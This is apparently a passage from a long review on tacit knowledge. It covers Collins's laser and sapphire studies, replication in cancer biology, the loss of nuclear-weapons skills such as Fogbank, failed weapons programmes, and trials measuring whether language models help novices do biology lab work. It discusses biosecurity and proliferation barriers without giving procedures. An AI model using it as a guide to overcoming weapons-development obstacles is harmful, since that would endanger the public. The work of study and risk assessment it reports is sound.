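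A model can also outperform everyone who contributed to its training data. For *Transcendence* (2024), Edwin Zhang and colleagues trained a model on online chess games between players rated no higher than 1,000, and it played at about 1,500 when it chose its most probable move nearly every time. Weak players make different mistakes, so choosing the most probable move works like a majority vote in which the mistakes tend to cancel out. A model trained on players rated up to 1,500 showed no such gain. Voting also can't remove mistakes that all the players share, so this kind of imitation will not produce grandmaster play from beginners' games.

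### Taste that nobody wrote down

Unlike the winner of a chess game, the quality of a short story depends on what readers like. Spangher and colleagues applied the data processing inequality to this kind of judgement in a large preference study. The inequality implies that written criteria derived from a set of judged texts can't carry more information than the texts and judgements, and that a computer program based on those criteria can't carry more than the criteria. The researchers measured how much predictive power is lost at each step.

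One of their tasks was to predict which stories readers voted up on r/WritingPrompts, a forum where people write fiction in response to a prompt. The score is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen popular story above an unpopular one, so guessing gives 0.5. Several automatic methods proposed criteria, such as whether a story can be read aloud without stumbling. Eight criteria scored 0.607, and 144 scored 0.665. The researchers estimated how many criteria they had missed with a technique ecologists use to count animals, which assumes that few remain if each new search mostly finds ones already known. They estimated that adding the missing criteria would raise the score to at most 0.668. A model trained directly on the stories and votes scored 0.79, or an estimated 0.73 after they removed the influence of features unrelated to quality.

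The part of the direct learner's ranking that the criteria could not reproduce accounted for 85% of its advantage, which suggests that it did more than combine the same criteria more effectively. When the two methods disagreed about which of several research papers would be highly cited, the direct learner was right 4.4 times as often.

A field's reputation for being hard to explain was a poor predictor of how much written criteria would miss. The criteria missed about 15% of what was predictable in votes for jokes and between 8% and 26% in mathematics, depending on the task. Two people who read the texts that the criteria had undervalued often noticed clear writing, a twist or a new idea. They could name these qualities but often struggled to describe them further.

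Spangher and colleagues do not claim that their direct learner picked up all the taste there was. It learned from records of what people chose, and many kinds of expert judgement leave far fewer such records than internet voting does.

### Concepts that models fail to pass on

A model that has picked up a concept may not be able to convey it in words. Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, tested this with a guessing game. A sender model labels a set of texts by a criterion, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise. A receiver model sees 30 of the labelled texts, but not the criterion, and writes down the criterion it thinks the sender used. The sender then labels new texts twice, once by its own criterion and once by the receiver's, and the researchers calculate how much information the two sets of labels share. If the receiver has understood,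 the labels match. The researchers also searched for the best wording of each criterion, so that they would not mistake a clumsy instruction for a limit of language.

To see what happens as models improve, they compared 14 openly available models, the largest with 73 billion weights. They ranked these by a capability index *z*, based on 240 judgements that a program could check. For each of 1,270 concepts they fitted a straight line and also an S-shaped curve,

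y = L / (1 + e^(−k(z − z₀))),

which climbs most steeply at z₀ and levels off at a ceiling L. They compared each ceiling with a threshold, which was how well the three most capable models did on mechanical rules such as "this text contains at least one question mark".

| Shape of the curve | Concepts | What this group has more of than the others |
|---|---|---|
| Levels off, with a ceiling that may reach the threshold | 321 | Local patterns, such as a set-up and punchline |
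| Still rising at the most capable model | 884 | Structure across a whole text, such as a consistent invented world |
| Levels off below the threshold | 65 | Identity and social groups, such as a comedian's persona |

Spangher and colleagues connect the 65 concepts with Collins's collective tacit knowledge, since the meaning of an in-joke depends on the group that shares it. The connection is only a tendency, because about 23% of the 65 are mainly about identity or social groups, a larger share than among the other concepts but still a minority. The 65 also include a scientific paper's conciseness and its data availability statement, which any outsider could learn to judge.

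Showing examples worked no better than describing the criterion. Adding two texts that fitted the criterion and two that did not raised the shared information by only 0.006 bits in the two models where it helped at all, and giving the receiver 90 labelled texts instead of 30 didn't help. The extra training that turns a raw language model into an assistant improved agreement on the other concepts but had almost no effect on the 65 concepts.

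People often do better. The researchers found published studies of human agreement for 37 of the 65 concepts. In 28 of these (76%), people agreed moderately or well, scoring at least 0.4 on scales where 0 is usually chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Annotators scored 0.72 on whom a dark-humour meme was targeting and 0.82 on whether a television scene contained parody, but only 0.19 on whether a joke's premise was original. For concepts that models conveyed well or were improving on, human agreement was low in 53% of the 679 cases with a study. So the limits seem to come from particular kinds of reader, not from language itself.

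The high human scores came almost entirely from trained coders following written instructions, called a codebook. Untrained people agreed far less. In the scaling comparison, the models had a definition of each concept, typically 17 words long for the 65 concepts. The studies therefore suggest that people with a common background, some training and a good manual can apply these concepts consistently. They don't show that people share something no text could convey.

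### What the extrapolation assumes

The number 65 comes from the curves rather than directly from the guessing game. For the curves, the researchers gave each model the definition of a concept and measured how closely its labels agreed with the consensus of the other models. A low ceiling therefore means that more capable models do not converge on the same reading. This could be because they lack tacit knowledge or because a short definition leaves open whose point of view to take. Nobody has tested whether stating the point of view would help.

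Measuring against a consensus is also unreliable when a model is better than the group. Spangher and colleagues tested GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model far more capable than the other 14. It stayed below the threshold on all 65 concepts, but also on 64 of 65 comparison concepts, so the first result isn't strong confirmation. On the mechanical rules, it was more accurate than the most capable of the 14 but agreed less with the consensus. The test therefore can't distinguish a model that understands a concept less well than the others from one that understands it better.

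The count also depends on how the models are spaced along the capability scale. Only 12 concepts level off below the threshold with another index built from the same 240 judgements, but 273 do when the models are spaced evenly by rank. When the researchers split the test texts in half and analysed each half separately, only 15 of the original 65 concepts levelled off below the threshold in both. The 884 rising curves are no more reliable as a forecast of success. The data could not determine a ceiling for 99% of them, because they had not flattened by the most capable model tested.

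Another explanation for many of the 65 is that the models were given unsuitable texts. Forty-one of the concepts concern humour, and the researchers had tested these on short jokes from Reddit. A single joke can't show a persona that a comedian maintains over many performances. When the researchers switched to published humour pieces, shared information in the guessing game rose by 0.066 bits for the humour concepts they could compare, but did not rise for a matched group. The gain was similar with a larger model. In Collins's terms, much of this was relational tacit knowledge, which the models could pass on once the texts included what the concept referred to. Some concepts did not improve, such as whether a joke would spread online, which depends on an audience outside the text. The evidence suggests that these models still handle some socially rooted concepts poorly, but it does not give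 a reliable estimate of how many. No experiment tested whether a longer message would have worked.

### Whether this counts as tacit knowledge

Budding argues that language models can have tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defined it in 1990. Davies wanted a category between a system like Cyc, which contains its rules as written statements, and a system whose behaviour merely fits a rule. Merely fitting a rule is a weak condition because the same behaviour can fit several rules. For example, the behaviour of a network that tells cats from dogs may fit "pointy ears mean cat" and "slit pupils mean cat" equally well. The philosopher W. V. Quine had raised a similar problem for Chomsky, asking how anyone could know which of several possible grammars a speaker was using.

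Davies answered by looking at the causes inside the system. He set three conditions, which Budding explains with a network that names the city where a landmark stands. First, the network's inputs and outputs must mean something. Second, a single internal mechanism must handle all the inputs that depend on the same fact, such as every sentence about where the Eiffel Tower is. Third, those inputs must share some feature that activates the mechanism. Davies thought that typical neural networks failed the third condition, because a word like "coffee" produces a different pattern of activity in each context. Budding replies that the patterns only need to be similar, and language models do represent words with related meanings by similar lists of numbers.

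The main evidence comes from a 2022 experiment in which Kevin Meng and colleagues changed a few of a model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When they reworded the question, the model's answers still fitted the new location, while most unrelated answers stayed the same. If the model had memorised each sentence separately, the change would have affected only one sentence. Budding calls this evidence preliminary. The edits sometimes failed to carry over or disturbed other facts, and another team found that changing different parts of the network worked about as well, so the method may not reveal where a fact is stored.

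Countless authors have written that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, so the fact is explicit in text. A model's knowledge of it is still tacit in Davies's sense, because nobody can simply read it off the model's weights. Polanyi was concerned instead with what people can't say, and a model could meet Davies's conditions while knowing only what people had written. Othello-GPT is a better example for the objection about unwritten knowledge, because changing its internal board changes its moves and no transcript described the board. Some philosophers also doubt that Davies's category counts as knowledge, since a system could meet his conditions without having any beliefs. Budding leaves that dispute aside.

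Cheng sees a closer likeness to human skill and compares training to an apprenticeship. The apprentice watches the master, tries the job and is corrected until the movements are right, much as a model reads, predicts and has its weights corrected. But a master baker corrects what the apprentice did to the dough, while training on text corrects only how well the model predicted somebody's words. These corrections are the same when the skill itself produces text, so the comparison works well for grammar and fairly well for programming.

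A cookbook may tell readers to knead until the dough feels like an earlobe. From text, a model can learn when bakers give this advice, what they do if the dough is too wet, and which mistakes they report afterwards. It can use this to help someone whose bread has failed, and models also do well on written questions about failed virology experiments. But somebody still has to feel the dough and describe it accurately, and a beginner may not know what to report.

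## How much laboratory and weapons know-how never reaches print?

Early in 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA (transversely excited atmospheric) laser, a carbon-dioxide laser that worked at atmospheric pressure, about twice the pressure anyone else had managed. The laser needs an electric current to spread evenly through the gas, but at high pressure the current tends to jump through as a spark. The equipment was inexpensive, at £500 to £2,000, and someone who had already built one laser could build another of the simplest type in a few days.

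Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, traced how laboratories other than the inventors' learned to build the TEA laser. In the summer of 1971 he found two government and five university laboratories in Britain that had built one or were trying to. He interviewed their staff, and later visited five North American laboratories that had helped bring the technique to Britain. The inventors had published an article in June 1970, and about thirteen papers citing it appeared every quarter. Several groups had tried to build the laser from written sources alone, including unpublished reports, but nobody Collins spoke to had succeeded.

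Some gaps in the literature were deliberate. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article was "always enough to show that you've done it" but never enough to let anyone else do it. Some scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, so visitors learned only what they knew to ask about.

Other gaps existed because the builders themselves did not know what made the laser work, not because they were keeping secrets. One had four theories that contradicted each other. Another laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. One British group found that precision impossible to achieve. But a second British group had built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American group had built one using lengths of aluminium banister rail as electrodes.

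The laboratories that succeeded had learned through visits, phone calls or exchanges of staff. Collins mapped twelve such transfers, and in all of them the source already had a working laser. Two attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built a laser failed. Nearly all the transfers grew out of earlier dealings or personal acquaintance. One came about because a scientist had been best man at the wedding of someone at the other laboratory.

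Collins admitted that his case probably suited his argument unusually well, since the field was too new for anyone to have learned its habits as a student. The early articles were also poor instructions because their authors mainly wanted to establish that they had been first. A later article included scale drawings and part numbers, but an American group that wanted to follow it still phoned the authors first, and changed the electrode material after the call. When Collins wrote, he did not know whether the group had succeeded. His study shows that the early articles were inadequate, but leaves open how much more complete ones could have conveyed.

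### Twenty years to repeat a measurement

Collins (2000), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, describes a much longer delay. The quality factor of a material, or Q, expresses how slowly its vibrations die away. If a crystal vibrates *f* times a second, the size of the vibration after *t* seconds is

A(t) = A₀ e^(−πft/Q),

where A₀ is its size at the start. From about 1980, Vladimir Braginsky's team at Moscow State University reported values of up to 4 × 10⁸ for sapphire. At 40,000 vibrations a second, a crystal that good takes about 53 minutes to fall to 37% of its starting movement. Western groups wanted sapphire mirrors for gravitational-wave detectors, but until 1999 none of them had measured more than about 5 × 10⁷, which corresponds to less than seven minutes.

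The experimenters hang the crystal from a thread in a vacuum, set it vibrating and follow the movement with a laser. Most faults, such as friction where the thread touches the crystal, make the measured Q too low. So experimenters who got a low reading could not tell from it whether the Russians were wrong, had better crystals or were better at the measurement.

In 1998 members of a Glasgow University group spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian physicist whom Collins calls Chekhov then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q, but the Glasgow group came to trust Chekhov because his small adjustments improved the results and he correctly predicted what would make them worse. He left them a crystal, which they suspended in twenty different ways over three weeks without getting a Q above about 2 × 10⁷. He then told them he had checked the Moscow notebooks and the crystal was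 not as good as he had said, and they still believed him. In June 1999, after another week's work with Chekhov, they measured a Q above 10⁸. One of them later repeated the result at Stanford with no Russian present.

Some of what Chekhov taught the Glasgow group was already in print. In their book, the Russians stressed the importance of a fatty film, such as pork fat, between thread and crystal, and they included a diagram showing a very short thread. But a reader could easily take the diagram for a rough sketch, and there is no vocabulary for the right amount of fat. Chekhov sometimes greased the thread by running it behind his ear, and the group found that this worked better with some people's skin than with others'. They also learned patience from him, because he would keep making tiny changes for days when they had been inclined to accept a value that came up several times in a morning.

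Collins thinks scientists could convey some of this patience in print by reporting how many months and attempts a result took and how many attempts a new sample still needs. Personal contact was also not essential to repeating the measurement, since an Australian group briefly mentioned in July 1999 that it had matched the Russian results independently.

### How often a methods section is enough

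These two cases can't show how common the problem is, because sociologists have little reason to study experiments that everyone repeats without trouble. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology took a broader sample, setting out in 2013 to repeat 193 experiments from 53 influential papers. Errington, Denis and colleagues, in *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (2021), report that they could not design a complete protocol for any of the 193 from the paper alone.

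About half the experiments needed only "few" or "some" clarifications, while a fifth needed "strong" or "extreme" ones. Typical omissions were a reagent's catalogue number, the cell density, or the days on which tumours were measured. The original authors could usually have supplied these details in a few lines. They were very or extremely helpful with 41% of the experiments, but gave no help or never replied for 32%. One request for details got the reply that "a standard procedure was used".

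Most of this was relational tacit knowledge, in Collins's later terms, and an email was often enough to get it. But full instructions did not always solve the problem. The project published peer-reviewed protocols for 87 experiments and often had the original materials as well. Of the 76 experiments it started, 51 still needed changes, and the replicators made all the necessary changes in only 21. In one experiment, they could not detect a glow from tumour cells in mice until they selected brighter cells and ran a pilot study to find new timings. They abandoned another after trying new cells and the original authors' suggestions.

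Errington and colleagues can't tell how many of these difficulties arose because the replicators lacked some unrecognised skill. An original result may have been wrong, or the replicators may have departed from a protocol without noticing. Delays and rising costs also helped reduce the number of completed experiments to 50. The replicators also aimed for faithful copies, which require more detail than a laboratory needs to produce the same effect by any method that works.

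### Could nuclear weapons be uninvented?

In a 1995 article, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that societies can lose tacit knowledge if nobody practises it. Libraries will preserve the physics of nuclear weapons, but if nobody designed or built one for perhaps two generations, the practical skill might disappear. A state that wanted such weapons would then have to reinvent them, even if it had the old documents.

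Their first evidence is that the original physicists badly underestimated the work. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the Los Alamos laboratory, thought that about six people could solve the theoretical problems of the bomb. Less than three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had expected to be simple.

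The second is how long it took others to copy the result. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of an American bomb. Mackenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, point out that the Soviet copy still took four years, slightly longer than the American original, even though the project had excellent physicists and Stalin's full support. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although several of its scientists had worked on the American project. But both countries had to build an industry to produce the nuclear material, and the Soviet Union had to do so in the ruins of a war, so these times do not measure the missing skill alone.

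MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former members of weapons laboratories. By then the designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, but they insisted that human judgement was still needed. Only a few dozen people in the United States were fully experienced designers. The interviews are more direct evidence, though the designers' field was shrinking and they had an interest in saying that nothing could replace them.

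MacKenzie and Spinardi qualified their conclusion. Later builders know that the task is possible, which the German and Soviet governments had doubted until 1945. After Hiroshima, the Soviet Union turned a modest research effort into a top priority. Builders can also find relevant skills in civilian nuclear power and other industries. The two sociologists could not rule out someone making a crude weapon fairly quickly by taking short cuts. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) therefore treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as only one part of "unmaking" a weapons complex, alongside the loss of its materials and institutions.

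An American experiment in the 1960s came closer to testing what people can do by reading. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes how the Livermore laboratory chose three young physicists for their ignorance of nuclear weapons and asked them to produce a credible design from unclassified sources, which they did. Nobody built the weapon, so the experiment provides little evidence about manufacturing skill, and the three already had years of physics training. But their success is evidence against the idea that a newcomer has to learn design from someone who has already done it.

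### Fogbank

The United States has had to reconstruct its own process for making Fogbank, a secret, code-named material in some of its nuclear warheads. In the early 1990s the government decided to stop making Fogbank and dismantle the plant, but in 2000 it decided to make more for its ageing W76 warheads. By then most of the original staff were no longer available, according to TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, so engineers worked from historical records and built a new facility.

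They had a tentative method by March 2007, but final tests showed problems with the material. An emergency effort that began in September also failed, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Fog of War*. They solved the problem in 2008, after spending $69 million.

The problem seems to have been a missing impurity. According to Historic Mysteries, a popular history website, the original makers had relied on the impurity without knowing it, and modern cleaning removed the substance that produced it. Once the engineers understood this, they could control the quality better than their predecessors had. NukeWatch's *Curating the Stockpile*, a disarmament group's comment on a Los Alamos article, also points to an impurity. If this account is right, the retired workers could not have explained what was missing, but repeating the old process exactly, with equally impure materials, might still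 have worked even if no one knew why.

Whether the Americans had lost the knowledge is disputed. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, concluded in 2009 that they had, because they had kept few records and almost all the experts had left. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the warheads, denied this in answers published in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009). It said the problems were normal for a new production line, but admitted that the experts' departures had made them worse.

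The GAO also blamed management. The weapons agency had a plan to avoid such delays but failed to carry it out effectively, and the first refurbished warhead was a year late. NukeWatch adds that people had used the loss of Fogbank to argue for new warheads, so some of them had a reason to make it sound serious. Better records might have helped. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) reports that staff at Rocky Flats, another closed weapons plant, documented every process in detail, and that their records still inform the laboratory's decisions.

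### Why well-funded programmes failed

Iraq's nuclear programme is a test of how far a state can get with documents and purchased equipment. MacKenzie and Spinardi recount that the Iraqis searched the open literature thoroughly, had plenty of computing power and bought specialised machines from Western companies. But the programme, which seems to have begun in the mid-1970s, had not produced a weapon by the Gulf War of 1991. A shortage of skilled people held it back, but so did Israel's bombing of a reactor in 1981 and the interception of some of the equipment by foreign authorities.

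Skilled people also need an organisation that lets them work together. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Michael Aaron Dennis lists scientists, materials and institutions that can manage a large construction project among the requirements for a nuclear weapon. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley compared the large American and Soviet biological weapons programmes with smaller efforts, including those of Iraq and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. She argued that how far each one got depended less on money, equipment and published science than on whether specialists stayed together long enough to learn from each other and whether their managers let them share what they learned. Secrecy hindered both, because leaders who feared discovery divided the work among groups and restricted contact between them.

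In *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013), Kathleen Vogel criticised American intelligence analysts for judging biological threats mainly by the technology available. Vogel argued that they should also study the skills and working relationships of the people who would have to use it, and how their laboratories were run. Aum Shinrikyo, for example, had a great deal of money and some scientifically trained members, yet its biological attacks in the early 1990s caused no known deaths.

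These histories do not isolate tacit knowledge as the cause of failure. If managers stopped specialists from talking, a programme could fail even when everything the specialists knew would have fitted in a manual. Some leaders also set unrealistic goals or valued loyalty over competence. The historical record can't show how the same people would have done under good management, and a failed programme is weak evidence about a group that avoids its mistakes. It does show that someone who adds up a programme's funds, equipment and scientists can greatly overestimate what it will achieve.

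### Skill that moves into equipment

A physicist told Collins that starting a helium-neon laser once took so much patience that "you would never believe it" could work unless you already knew. Manufacturers later sold these lasers ready-made, with the mirrors aligned and the tube sealed, so supermarket cashiers could use them to read barcodes without needing that patience.

Collins calls this "turnkey" packaging. It happened to the TEA laser within a few years, when two Canadian firms began manufacturing it. One British laboratory bought a finished laser after failing to build its own. Biologists buy kits for jobs such as extracting DNA, with the solutions already mixed and the steps numbered. A skill that was essential when someone first did an experiment may therefore matter little to someone repeating it twenty years later.

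Equipment rarely replaces all the skill, though. The cancer researchers could buy many of their reagents but still had to adapt most of their protocols, and Iraq's engineers had to learn to use the machines they had bought. Building skill into a product also depends on somebody wanting to sell it. Lasers had many customers, but nobody had a commercial reason to make Fogbank easy to produce.

### A machine in the reader's place

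The readers in these cases were people, usually specialists reading the literature of one field. A language model could bring in knowledge from other fields. Any good electronics textbook explains that a long lead has a higher inductance, so a model might have told the laser builders to check their leads. But if the people who had tried banister rail for the electrodes never wrote about it, the model could not have learned from published sources that it would work. It might have proposed a rough version of the idea as a cheap experiment, but somebody would still have had to build the laser to find out whether it worked.

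Many of the missing details were also available on request. A model that can send email could request a catalogue number as easily as Errington and colleagues did, and might also get no help about a third of the time. The histories can't show how much such help would achieve, but researchers have begun to measure this in trials with laboratory beginners.

Most of the builders eventually succeeded. Missing know-how delayed the laser groups by months and may have delayed the sapphire groups by much of two decades, though few people were working on the sapphire problem and the Cold War limited visits. These cases are better evidence that a lack of unwritten knowledge slows people down than that it stops them, but groups that gave up early are less likely to appear in the record.

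Scientists usually report the run that worked and leave out the months of failed runs, so a model trained on published papers also learns little about failure. The Glasgow group had read the Russians' results and still stopped too early, because they could not learn from print how long to keep trying. A model could likewise advise someone to give up too soon or underestimate how long a plan will take.

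## Does a knowledgeable AI make a novice competent at the laboratory bench?

Written tests suggest that language models can already answer many questions about why experiments fail. The Virology Capabilities Test (2025) covers practical problems in virology laboratories, and each question requires the test-taker to pick out all the true statements from a list. OpenAI's o3, a leading model of early 2025, outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties. So either much of this troubleshooting knowledge has been written down, or a model can infer it from what has. In either case, the result doesn't show that a beginner could carry out the advice.

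### Beginners on written problems

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave the virology test and seven other sets of biology problems to 57 people with little or no experience of complex experiments. In some attempts, participants could use only the internet, and in the rest they could also use several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

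With models, the beginners were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is a ratio of odds. Without models they got about 5% right, which is odds of 5 to 95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, and converting back gives

0.219 / (1 + 0.219) ≈ 18%,

close to the "over 17%" that Zhang and colleagues report. Accuracy therefore rose about three and a half times.

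On the virology test, beginners scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without, while experts who could use the internet but no models scored 22.2%. Beginners with models beat the experts on three of the four problem sets that both groups tried. However, only ten people answered most of the written questions, and they switched between working with and without models.

The models often scored higher alone than beginners did when using them. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49% by itself, while beginners using models scored 25%. The beginners were therefore missing some of the models' knowledge even before any laboratory work.

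Beginners did no better with models on one long virology design problem, scoring 53% with them and 58% without. Zhang and colleagues had given every beginner the published paper behind the problem, so nobody needed a model to find it. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, which makes the result hard to interpret.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of whether help from AI carries over to physical work. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none of whom had more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual filters on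 dangerous biology.

All participants had four hours' training in using language models, then 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. The five tasks were measuring tiny volumes of liquid, keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring an amount of RNA. The middle three were the core tasks because together they resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers chose materials that could not be combined to make anything dangerous.

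Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and they could not ask anybody for help. They could try each task as often as they liked. The scientists who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The success rates come from Hong and colleagues and from *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial.

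| Task | Internet and models | Internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring tiny volumes | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The last row was the main result, which the researchers had specified in advance. It amounts to four people against five.

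The gap in growing cells was the clearest sign that models helped. If models made no difference, a gap at least that large in their favour would occur by chance about 6% of the time. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 79.7% of those with models succeeded, compared with 62.5% of those without, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance 2.5% of the time. People with models also succeeded about six days sooner on average. But Hong and colleagues compared the groups on several tasks without adjusting for the number of comparisons, so one promising result could be luck.

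### What a trial of this size could miss

Only nine people completed the core tasks, far fewer than Hong and colleagues had planned for. They had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to succeed, and a trial of 150 people would have had a 90% chance of detecting a difference that large.

If using models had doubled the odds of success, raising the success rate from the internet group's 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. If it had tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%, the chance would have been 73%. The main result is therefore weak evidence against modest help and better evidence against a very large effect.

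The researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model, which allowed for differences in people's skill and in the difficulty of the tasks, and used the results on each task to refine the estimates for the others. They estimated that access to language models multiplied the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42. The 95% credible interval was 0.74 to 2.62, meaning that the true figure has a 95% probability of lying in that range if the statistical model's assumptions hold. On the same assumptions, there is about an 86% probability that language models helped at all. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished. Still, the 3.5-fold gain on written problems is well above the range.

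The researchers also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps. More people in the model group than in the other group reached every step except the final one of assembling DNA. This count overstates the evidence, because anyone who reaches a late step must have passed the earlier ones, and some early steps consisted only of starting a task or requesting materials. When the researchers analysed how far each person got, they estimated an 81% to 96% probability that models helped, depending on the task. Models seem to have helped people get started, but it is unknown whether more of them would have finished with another two months.

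### The hands-on task was not the hardest

More than half the internet group managed to grow cells without a teacher, and models seemed to help most with this task. Missing know-how should have hurt most here, because growing cells depends on keeping everything sterile and judging by eye whether cells are healthy, skills people traditionally learn from someone who already has them. Hong and colleagues had not expected so many people to succeed at it.

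More than four fifths of participants in both groups failed to assemble DNA. Much of the difficulty was in planning, because they had to compare sequences and choose the right fragments and reagents before they could do anything useful at the bench. The models often gave wrong sequences and reagents. Participants with models made their first request for materials sooner than the others, but were no quicker to request the correct ones. These mistakes involved explicit knowledge, so a model that reasons better about sequences could avoid them without learning anything about manual technique.

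Models at the time may have been capable of more than the trial showed. In Zhang and colleagues' study, people with programming experience scored 78% with models and 17% without on a computer task about DNA fragments. That task differed from the trial's, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that some of the trial's participants got less help from their models than they could have.

Hong and colleagues suspect that an expert can spot a bad suggestion and ask a better question, while a beginner may spend days following the bad suggestion. People given models sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but those who used them more were not clearly more successful at growing cells. About 40% never uploaded a picture, although a photograph could have shown a model what a beginner did not know how to describe. Those who did upload pictures were no more successful. Over the eight weeks, people with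 models came to think less of the help they were getting, while those without became more convinced that models would have helped them.

### Why YouTube came first

Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Hong and colleagues think a demonstration may convey sterile technique or the look of healthy cells better than text can. A video can pass on some of what Collins calls relational and somatic tacit knowledge, because people filming their own work do not have to notice or describe everything they do.

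The ranking puts the models at a slight disadvantage because participants divided their use among three companies' products, so some who found models very useful may have named different ones. OpenAI's models generated 42% of the text, Google's 33% and Anthropic's 26%. Participants who searched YouTube more also tended to do better at growing cells, but this link was weak enough to be due to chance.

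The trial measured what the models added to YouTube videos, textbooks, journals and old forum discussions, all of which the comparison group had. The uplift could therefore be small even if the models gave excellent advice, because someone willing to spend an afternoon searching could find the same advice elsewhere.

### Ten volunteers at Los Alamos

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier, much smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make harmless bacteria produce a precursor of insulin, a task that takes about three days. Five had only the internet, and the other five also had OpenAI's o1 model.

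Three of the five people with the model completed the work on the first attempt, compared with one person in the internet group. After a second attempt, the totals were four in the model group and three in the internet group. A chemical analysis then confirmed that three people in the model group and two in the internet group had made the right product. If the model made no difference, a first-attempt gap at least that large in its favour would happen by chance about a quarter of the time. An expert also stepped in when volunteers got stuck, so the counts do not measure what they could have done alone.

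The researchers' observations were more informative than the counts. While preparing the trial, they tried a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, and it repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. In the final trial, o1 did not seem to have this problem, but its answers were so long that volunteers lost time reading them. The red button error is a small example of missing local knowledge. A model may be able to explain how such machines usually work, but the volunteer needs to know about the one on the bench, and a manual or a clear photograph could provide that information.

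### What forecasters expected

Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of the Boston trial before anyone knew them (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The group consisted of 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. These are the median predictions for completing all three core tasks.

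| | Internet alone | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists overestimated the beginners most, possibly because people who learned a skill long ago can forget how hard it was. With only 17 virologists, the gap between them and the other groups is uncertain. They were more accurate about the effect of the models than about the beginners' ability. They predicted a rise from 30% to 40%, a ratio of about 1.33, which is close to the pooled estimate of 1.42. The superforecasters' figures imply a doubling.

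Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again, this time knowing the trial's results. Their median estimate of the chance of a very large human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They expected 7% of the model group to succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. When they were asked to suppose that a repeat had found 25% succeeding with models and 5% without, their median estimate of the outbreak risk rose to 0.7%. They evidently thought that bench skill mattered, but that a lack of it was only one of several obstacles.

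### Weeks for some skills, years for others

In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) object to treating laboratory skill as a single obstacle. They write for SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and draw on some 60 years of laboratory experience among its scientists. They rank skills by how long people take to learn them.

| Skill | Time to learn it, according to Jia and colleagues |
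|---|---|
| Manual techniques, such as measuring liquids or working sterilely | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a whole procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local equipment and conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

Jia and colleagues argue that only the skills near the bottom of this list are serious barriers, and that the simplest ways to misuse biology don't require them. Many people can acquire basic skills, since American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related fields in 2022, and some 7,500 students enter an international competition in engineering organisms each year. Training materials are easy to find, and many procedures tolerate mistakes. They conclude that societies should not rely on inexperience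 for protection.

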